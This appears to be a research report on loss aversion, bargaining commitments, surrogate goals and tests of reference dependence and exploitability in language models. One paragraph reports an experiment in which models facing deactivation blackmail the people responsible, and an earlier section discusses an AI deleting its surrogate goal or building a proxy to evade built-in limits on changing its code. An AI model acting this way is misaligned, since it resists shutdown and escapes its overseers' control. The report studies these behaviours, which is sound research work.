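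Whether the change is worthwhile therefore depends on how many others have made it. Suppose two ordinary agents split the money equally, and a fraction q of agents are ordinary. An agent that insists on $80 averages 80q, while an ordinary agent averages 50q + 20(1 − q). Insisting is better if q is above 0.4. If agents keep changing until neither type does better, 60% of them will insist and the average payoff will fall from $50 to $32, even though each agent had a good reason to change.

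The $80 demand works like a seller's attachment to what he owns, which can raise the price he gets. A seller without this attachment might choose to acquire it if buyers could see it, and would then want to keep it fixed.

Blackmail gives an agent a similar reason to change. Miller and colleagues suggest that it could publicly adopt a strong dislike of giving in, but they point out that blackmail would be hard to define. The change shouldn't stop the agent from accepting a reasonable demand for $50 in the bargaining game, or from paying a barista $3.95 for a latte.

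A change to an agent's values can be sensible at the time but lead to later changes that the original agent would have hated. Suppose a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance in which each gives equal weight to both goals. A stronger agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its values. They agree because the extra thumbtacks outweigh the lost paperclips. The original paperclip maximiser has agreed to two changes, each an improvement by its values at the time, and now wants to rid the universe of paperclips.

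The agent could have prevented this by including in the first change a rule against any later change that was worse by its original utility. But its ally would then have had less reason to trust it, because the rule would have made it easier for the agent to drop its new concern for thumbtacks.

Outsiders can also bribe or threaten an agent into changing its utility function. According to *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), an agent that had become very poor might accept money to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated military system might avoid destruction by accepting new goals that kept some of its old ones. Reflective stability therefore doesn't protect an agent from such bribes and threats.

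### Would an agent keep a surrogate goal?

A surrogate goal, which gives threateners something harmless to aim at, is a deliberate change of this kind. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that the agent wouldn't keep it. In Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, the surrogate is a piece of paper with a particular string of characters on it, which the AI regards as the worst thing that could exist. The AI would realise that nobody would make such a paper if its own utility function didn't mention it, so it would leave the surrogate out of its successor's utility function.

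Whether the agent gains by doing this depends on how much the surrogate matters to it. The calculation below is original to this report and uses the earlier example of Bob's agent, which gives in 80% of the time when Alice demands $1,000. The agent minds Alice burning $500 of her own money as much as it minds losing Bob's $10,000. The money she spends on pressing her button doesn't count as burnt.

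| Successor's surrogate goal | Alice's threat | Average by the agent's present utility | Average for Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing burnt money | Burn $500 | −$2,800 | −$800 |
| None | Destroy Bob's $10,000 | −$2,800 | −$2,800 |
| Preventing a platinum sphere | Make the sphere | −$800 | −$800 |

The agent has no reason to delete the surrogate goal, because if it did, Alice would go back to threatening something it minds just as much. If it minded the burnt money more, say as much as losing $12,000, keeping the surrogate would score −$3,200 and the agent would prefer to delete it. Yudkowsky's paper is the worst thing imaginable to the AI, so his objection applies in full.

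Baumann acknowledges that the agent has a reason to replace the surrogate with a new one. It now really cares about burnt money, so it would like threats to target something it doesn't care about. Bob wouldn't mind, as long as Alice noticed each change and believed it. If she missed one, she might keep threatening to burn money after the agent had stopped caring about it.

Yudkowsky considers fixing this by choosing a surrogate that would occasionally occur anyway. A successor that didn't care about the surrogate would let it happen, so the present agent has a reason to pass the goal on. The surrogate's weight must then be small enough that the agent doesn't neglect everything else to prevent the surrogate from occurring. For early AI systems, he prefers not to give the AI a full description of human values, so that it has no list of the worst outcomes for anyone to use.

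Baumann thinks the instability might be overcome if the agent also cared about keeping its new values for their own sake. He admits that it isn't clear how to build this in, and that making changes impossible could backfire if a good reason for one came up later. Omohundro is more doubtful about such restrictions. He argues that an AI with a built-in revulsion to changing its own code would treat the revulsion as another obstacle, and might get around it by building a proxy that lacks it. A commitment to keep the surrogate goal would therefore have to cover anything that acts on the agent's behalf.

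Baumann finds it cleaner to leave the agent's values unchanged and have it use *updateless decision theory*, which means choosing the best overall policy in advance and following it whatever the agent learns later. Bob's agent would see that treating a threat to burn money like a threat to press the button costs Bob $800 on average instead of $2,800. It would adopt that policy while still caring only about what Bob cares about, so it would have no surrogate goal to delete.

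An agent that reconsiders at every step can't do this. Once Alice has threatened to burn her own $500, paying her $1,000 to stop would be a pure waste by Bob's values, so the agent would refuse. Alice would expect this and threaten to press the button instead. A separate program that rewrites surrogate threats before the agent sees them would solve the problem only if the agent can't switch it off after a threat arrives.

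## Measuring reference dependence in people and language models

The agents in earlier sections had specified utility functions, so λ was known. For a person or a language model, an observer has to infer λ from behaviour. Testers mostly offer gambles that mix gains and losses, offer to trade something the subject owns, or describe the same payoffs first as gains and then as losses. A subject can look loss-averse on one of these tests but not on another.

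### Accepting and refusing gambles

The usual test for λ offers an even chance of winning G or losing L, varies the amounts, and records which bets the subject accepts. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, use a short list in which the win is always $6 and the loss rises from $2 to $7 in steps of a dollar. Suppose the subject accepts the bets that risk $2, $3 and $4 and refuses the rest. The loss at which it switches lies between $4 and $5, so λ lies between 6/5 and 6/4. The estimate is the average:

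λ = (6/5 + 6/4)/2 = 1.35.

Such a short list gives coarse estimates. A subject with no loss aversion (λ = 1) is indifferent to an even chance of winning or losing $6. If it refuses that bet but accepts the one that risks $5, its estimate is 1.1. If it accepts that bet but refuses the one that risks $7, its estimate is 0.93. Estimates from 0.93 to 1.1 are therefore compatible with no loss aversion.

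The list also can't separate loss aversion from a general reluctance to gamble. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, vary both amounts from $5 to $14 and fit

P(accept) = σ(β₀ + β_G G + β_L L),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The estimate of λ is −β_L/β_G, and β₀ captures reluctance that doesn't depend on the stakes. Suppose a subject always wants a dollar more than an even bet would give it. It is indifferent to winning $6 or losing $5, and also to winning $11 or losing $10. On the full grid its λ is 1, but on a list where the win is always $6 it looks like a subject with a λ of about 1.2.

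Curvature can also raise the estimate. A subject with an exponent of 0.88, a λ of 2.25 and no probability weighting accepts a bet only if it could win about 2.5 times what it could lose, so the short list gives it a λ of 2.5. Rabin's argument implies that the tester also has to repeat the bets at different levels of wealth to show that there is a reference point at all.

### Trading goods and changing the description

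In the exchange test, owners state the lowest price at which they would sell a good, and non-owners state the highest price they would pay for it. Loss aversion predicts that the selling price will be higher. It will be λ times the buying price if subjects don't count ordinary spending as a loss, and λ² times if they do. The tester therefore has to know the subjects' reference point for money to calculate λ from the two prices.

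The framing test describes the same final payoffs in two ways to try to move the reference point, as in Kahneman and Tversky's pair of problems. If the choice reverses, the change in description has probably moved the reference point of an agent whose value function is curved. The pair can't be used to estimate λ, because λ doesn't affect either choice. If the choice doesn't reverse, the reference point may still have moved. For example, the 1,000-unit agent would be indifferent in both problems because its value function is straight on each side of the kink.

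### Human benchmarks

*Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) pooled 607 estimates of λ from 150 articles. The mean was 1.955, a little below Tversky and Kahneman's 2.25, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102.

Other estimates are lower. Yechiam and Tarabeih cite Walasek, Mullett and Stewart's meta-analysis of 17 studies, which found a mean of 1.31. They also cite Yechiam and Zeif's reanalysis of Brown and colleagues' data, which found a mean of 1.07 for lotteries with gains and losses of equal size, presented in no particular order. FORRT's *Moderating Loss Aversion*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, describes new experiments by Zeif and Yechiam. They reproduced an earlier finding of loss aversion using its original design, but in five studies with 2,001 participants, they found no loss aversion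 for small amounts when gains and losses were symmetric and in random order.

Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, collected 812 estimates of prospect theory's parameters from 166 papers and found that these also vary systematically with how researchers elicit them. A λ of about 2 therefore summarizes published experiments fairly well, but it is a poor prediction for a new experiment with small, symmetric bets.

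Researchers also disagree about whether the endowment effect reflects loss aversion. If it does, the people who most dislike mixed gambles should also show the largest gaps between selling and buying prices. *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion* (Chapman, Dean and colleagues, 2023) tested this in four surveys of 4,000 American adults, who bought and sold lotteries for real stakes. People asked more as sellers than they would pay as buyers, but the gap was only weakly related to their loss aversion in gambles. The two prices were at best weakly correlated.

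The gap may also depend on the experiment's procedures. *Is the Endowment Effect Real?*, an online forum post, quotes work by Plott and Zeiler, who could make the gap appear or disappear by changing their procedures. They found no gap when they used a full set of controls for misunderstandings. Collins (2019), in *The case against loss aversion*, says inertia could also explain why people keep what they have.

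Chapman and colleagues' result is the hardest for the loss-aversion account to explain, because they did find an endowment effect but loss aversion did not predict it. A gap between buying and selling prices is therefore weak evidence about the loss-aversion coefficient λ, although it may still indicate how someone will behave as a seller.

### Gambles offered to language models

Tak and colleagues tested several fairly small open models, some of which can "think", meaning they write out their reasoning before answering. With thinking on, the Qwen3 models had a λ of about 1. Several models without thinking gave answers that made no sense, such as accepting a bet more readily when the possible loss was larger, so an estimate of λ from those answers would be meaningless.

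A λ of about 1 may not distinguish these models from people. The gains and losses in the grid covered the same range, and Yechiam and Zeif found that people showed little loss aversion in similar designs.

With thinking on, Qwen3-4B also treated probabilities almost linearly. This matters more for exploitability than its λ does, because probability weighting lets a seller profit from lottery tickets. But the lotteries that Tak and colleagues list had winning chances between 30% and 70%, so they are weak evidence of how the model would treat a one-in-a-million jackpot.

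When the prize was the same, most of the models nearly always preferred an urn with a known 50–50 mix of balls to one with an unknown mix. A tester who leaves the odds of a gamble vague could therefore mistake a dislike of unknown odds for loss aversion.

Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, offered nine chat models choices between gambles and sure amounts, with stakes of £0.20 to £12. Their estimates of λ ranged from 0.88 to 1.59. For the two models they studied most closely, λ varied with how they presented the choices, from 1.005 to 1.04 for gpt-5-nano and from 1.07 to 1.28 for kimi-k2.5. Five of the nine models took the gamble at least 94% of the time when its average payoff was higher than the sure amount, and at most 10% of the time when it was lower.

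When Marks and Vollberg asked models how they would feel about one outcome at a time, eight of the nine gave more intense ratings to gains than to equal losses, the opposite of loss aversion. The ratings levelled off quickly as the amounts grew, with exponents between 0.01 and 0.37. When the two closely studied models rated all the outcomes in a single prompt, their exponents rose to between 0.87 and 0.98. The imbalance between gains and losses disappeared for gpt-5-nano, while kimi-k2.5 rated losses slightly more intensely. The ratings didn't reliably explain choices better than the money amounts did, so they are a poor way to estimate how a model will trade.

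### Models that copy a described bias

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about loss aversion, and some will show it if the prompt describes it. Yechiam and Tarabeih described an invented experiment to GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5-72B, then offered the models the researchers' list of bets. When the participants in the invented experiment were loss-averse, λ averaged about 1.24 for GPT-4o and 1.74 for Qwen. When the participants favoured gains, the averages were 1.07 and about 0.93. It made almost no difference whether the invented experiment had 43 participants or 10,583.

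Reading real research had a similar effect. GPT-4o's λ was 1.09 with nothing to read, 1.79 after the abstract by Brown and colleagues, and 1.04 after the one by Yechiam and Zeif. With the full papers, it was 1.52 after Brown and colleagues and 1.08 after Yechiam and Zeif. Qwen's λ differed much less between the two abstracts, at 1.17 after the first and 1.05 after the second.

The models may partly have been obeying the prompt, which told them to answer using only the information provided. The 1.09 needn't indicate loss aversion, since a subject with λ = 1 that refuses even bets would score about the same on this list. The 1.79, however, is close to the score of a subject that accepts a possible loss of $3 and refuses one of $4. Compared with its answers when it had nothing to read, GPT-4o was in effect turning down two more bets, worth $1 and $0.50 on average, though nobody else received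 the money it missed out on.

| Subject and test | λ |
|---|---|
| People, mean of 607 estimates (Brown and colleagues) | 1.96 |
| People, symmetric lotteries in no particular order (reanalysis by Yechiam and Zeif) | 1.07 |
| Qwen3 models with thinking on (Tak and colleagues) | About 1 |
| Nine chat models (Marks and Vollberg) | 0.88 to 1.59 |
| GPT-4o with nothing to read (Yechiam and Tarabeih) | 1.09 |
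| GPT-4o after the abstract by Brown and colleagues (Yechiam and Tarabeih) | 1.79 |

### Ownership and past prices

Tak and colleagues also asked models to price small items such as mugs and notebooks. Every model they tested set a lower price for selling an item than for buying it, the reverse of the endowment effect. Qwen3-4B's average price was $5.17 to sell and $7.89 to buy.

The selling price was still only $4.13 when Tak and colleagues reworded the question to say that the item was a gift and somebody else wanted to buy it. So the price probably wasn't low because the model assumed the owner wanted to get rid of the item. The researchers suggest that models trained to be helpful name a fair price instead of one that serves their own interests.

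Past prices can act as reference points in simulated markets. In Hashimoto, Takayanagi and colleagues (2025), *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models*, each model had bought ten shares at 300 and had to place one buy or sell order. The table shows how many times out of 100 each model sold.

| Current price | GPT-4o | Qwen-2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Above the purchase price, at a record high | 97 | 86 |
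| Above the purchase price, but below an earlier high | 85 | 87 |
| Below the purchase price, at a record low | 10 | 7 |
| Below the purchase price, but above an earlier low | 13 | 20 |

Both models mostly sold after a gain and bought more after a loss. GPT-4o sold less often if the price had fallen from an earlier high, as if the high were a second reference point. Llama 3.1 8B did the same, but Qwen didn't. Hashimoto and colleagues call the pattern loss aversion, but in prospect theory, diminishing sensitivity makes an agent seek risk after a loss.

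An agent without a reference point could trade this way if it expected prices to return to earlier levels. The prompt also listed the unrealised gain and the record prices, and included an instruction to keep the portfolio balanced. A better test would hold the model's price forecast fixed and vary only the price it had paid.

### Framing an auction

*Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) tested framing in an auction where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A bidder who cares only about money does best by bidding exactly what the prize is worth. Four older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, bid $2.67 too little on average.

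Two descriptions of the same auction made the model underbid more. Its bids were $3.44 too low on average when the prompt gave it an initial sum and presented outcomes as losses from that sum, and $3.40 too low when the prompt described the payment as a deduction from an endowment. Presenting everything as a gain had little effect, with bids $2.51 too low. The evidence for the endowment description is weak, because its effect on the size of bidding errors was no longer statistically significant after Zhu and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons.

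Zhu and colleagues say that loss aversion, naively applied, would predict the opposite, but the prediction depends on what the bidder counts as a loss. A bidder that counts the prize as a gain and the payment as a separate loss should bid its value divided by λ. For the average value of $24.50 and λ = 2, that bid is about $12 below value, so an extra shortfall of less than a dollar is small by comparison.

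The models may have been confused. Zhu and colleagues also asked them to rank schools in an assignment procedure where an honest ranking is always best. Most of the framings increased errors there too. One, which contrasted buying and selling prices, raised the error rate from 4.2% to about 12.6%. No money changes hands in that task, so a dislike of losing money can't explain the mistakes. More capable models were already close to honest bidding.

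### Why a single λ is hard to assign

These studies disagree partly because they measure different things. The same kind of model can have a λ of about 1 in gambles, price its own goods too low, and sell most of its shares after a gain. The instructions can also override the model's initial tendency.

When Tak and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to act afraid, it refused every mixed gamble, so they couldn't estimate λ. The effect was milder when they adjusted the model's internal activations to produce fear. The model then mainly required an extra fixed gain before it would risk any loss. When they told the model to act angry and offered it a choice between $20 and $30, it reasoned that an angry person might not care about money and answered that it was indifferent.

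In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models*, Dubedy (2026) told GPT-4.1 that it was rich, middle-income or poor and had it play a simulated slot machine. It played an average of 1.1 rounds as the rich persona, 7.8 as the middle-income one and 37.4 as the poor one. Dubedy interprets this as prospect theory, with the poor persona gambling to escape a loss. But the prompts also told the rich persona to avoid unnecessary risk and the poor one to take calculated risks. The experiment therefore shows that a prompt can greatly change how much a model gambles, but not that a reference point is responsible.

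In the auction, an instruction to be risk-averse lowered the average bid to $4.71 below value, while an instruction to seek risk led Claude 3.5 Haiku to bid $8.40 above value. Neither attitude to risk is a reason to bid anything other than the true value, so the models seem to have been acting out the attitude described in the instruction.

An estimate of λ therefore applies to a model together with its instructions, its thinking mode and the way the tester presents the choices. Someone judging a deployed agent should test it with the prompt it will use, then test it again after adding the kind of material a counterpart might send it.

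### From bias to exploitation

These studies measure biases, not exploitation. Although some come close, none has a counterpart choose a frame to make money from a model and then collect the money.

Yechiam and Tarabeih invented two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, and told the models that they were worth the same but that people preferred one of them. The models then chose between a coin flip that paid 10 units of one currency or 10 of the other, and a smaller sure amount. Even when the sure amount was only 5 units, about 17% of the simulated participants took it if it was in the popular currency, but none did if it was in the other. Anyone making this offer for real would have gained 5 units each time somebody took it. The effect remained when the choices described in the prompt gave no evidence of which currency people preferred, such as a choice of 28 Tenits over 26 Tanas.

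Qwen3-4B's prices suggest an even simpler trade. Somebody could buy a mug from the model for $5.17, sell it back for $7.89 and repeat, making $2.72 each time. The ordinary endowment effect doesn't allow this money pump, because people ask more for an item they own than they would pay to buy it. But these are stated prices, averaged over several items, and the model might detect the pattern if somebody actually traded with it.

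One of Dubedy's slot machines doubles the stake 35% of the time, so the house keeps 30 cents of each dollar on average. The poor persona also played this machine for longer than the other personas did. Its estimate of the risk barely changed from round to round. A casino could profit from such an agent, but in this case the owner had told it to take risks in the prompt.

*Agentic Misalignment Deterrence* (2026) is the nearest experiment to a threat. It uses scenarios where models facing deactivation blackmail the people responsible. The researchers told three models that an audit would take place with a probability of 0, 5, 10, 50 or 95%. Harmful behaviour fell by 18 to 49 percentage points as the stated probability rose. Naming the victims, either engineers who would lose their jobs or other copies of the agent that would be shut down, had no consistent effect, although the models generally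 acknowledged these consequences.

In this case the operator benefits, and most people would want the change in behaviour. But the result shows that a probability stated in the instructions can change what a model does. An outsider might be able to exploit this by announcing a made-up penalty, although the experiment put its warnings in the system prompt, which the operator controls. The experiment also doesn't measure loss aversion, which would require comparing the penalty with an equally large reward for behaving well.

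### What has not been tested

None of these studies lends a model a good and then raises its price, or quotes a low price and raises it once the model plans to buy. None compares a bribe with a threatened loss of the same size, measures what the model has left after a long series of trades, or checks whether a λ estimated from gambles predicts how much the model concedes in a negotiation.

The models also had no money of their own to lose, and most tests consisted of a single question. Such tests can't show whether an agent that manages an account for months starts to treat its current balance, or its forecast, as a reference point. Many of the models were small or old, and the auction results suggest that more capable ones may behave differently.

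A tester could measure exploitability directly, without estimating λ, by giving two groups of identical agents the same budget and opportunities to trade. In one group, a counterpart could use loans, changed quotes, reworded offers or threats, while in the other it could only state prices. The tester would then compare what the agents and counterparts held at the end.
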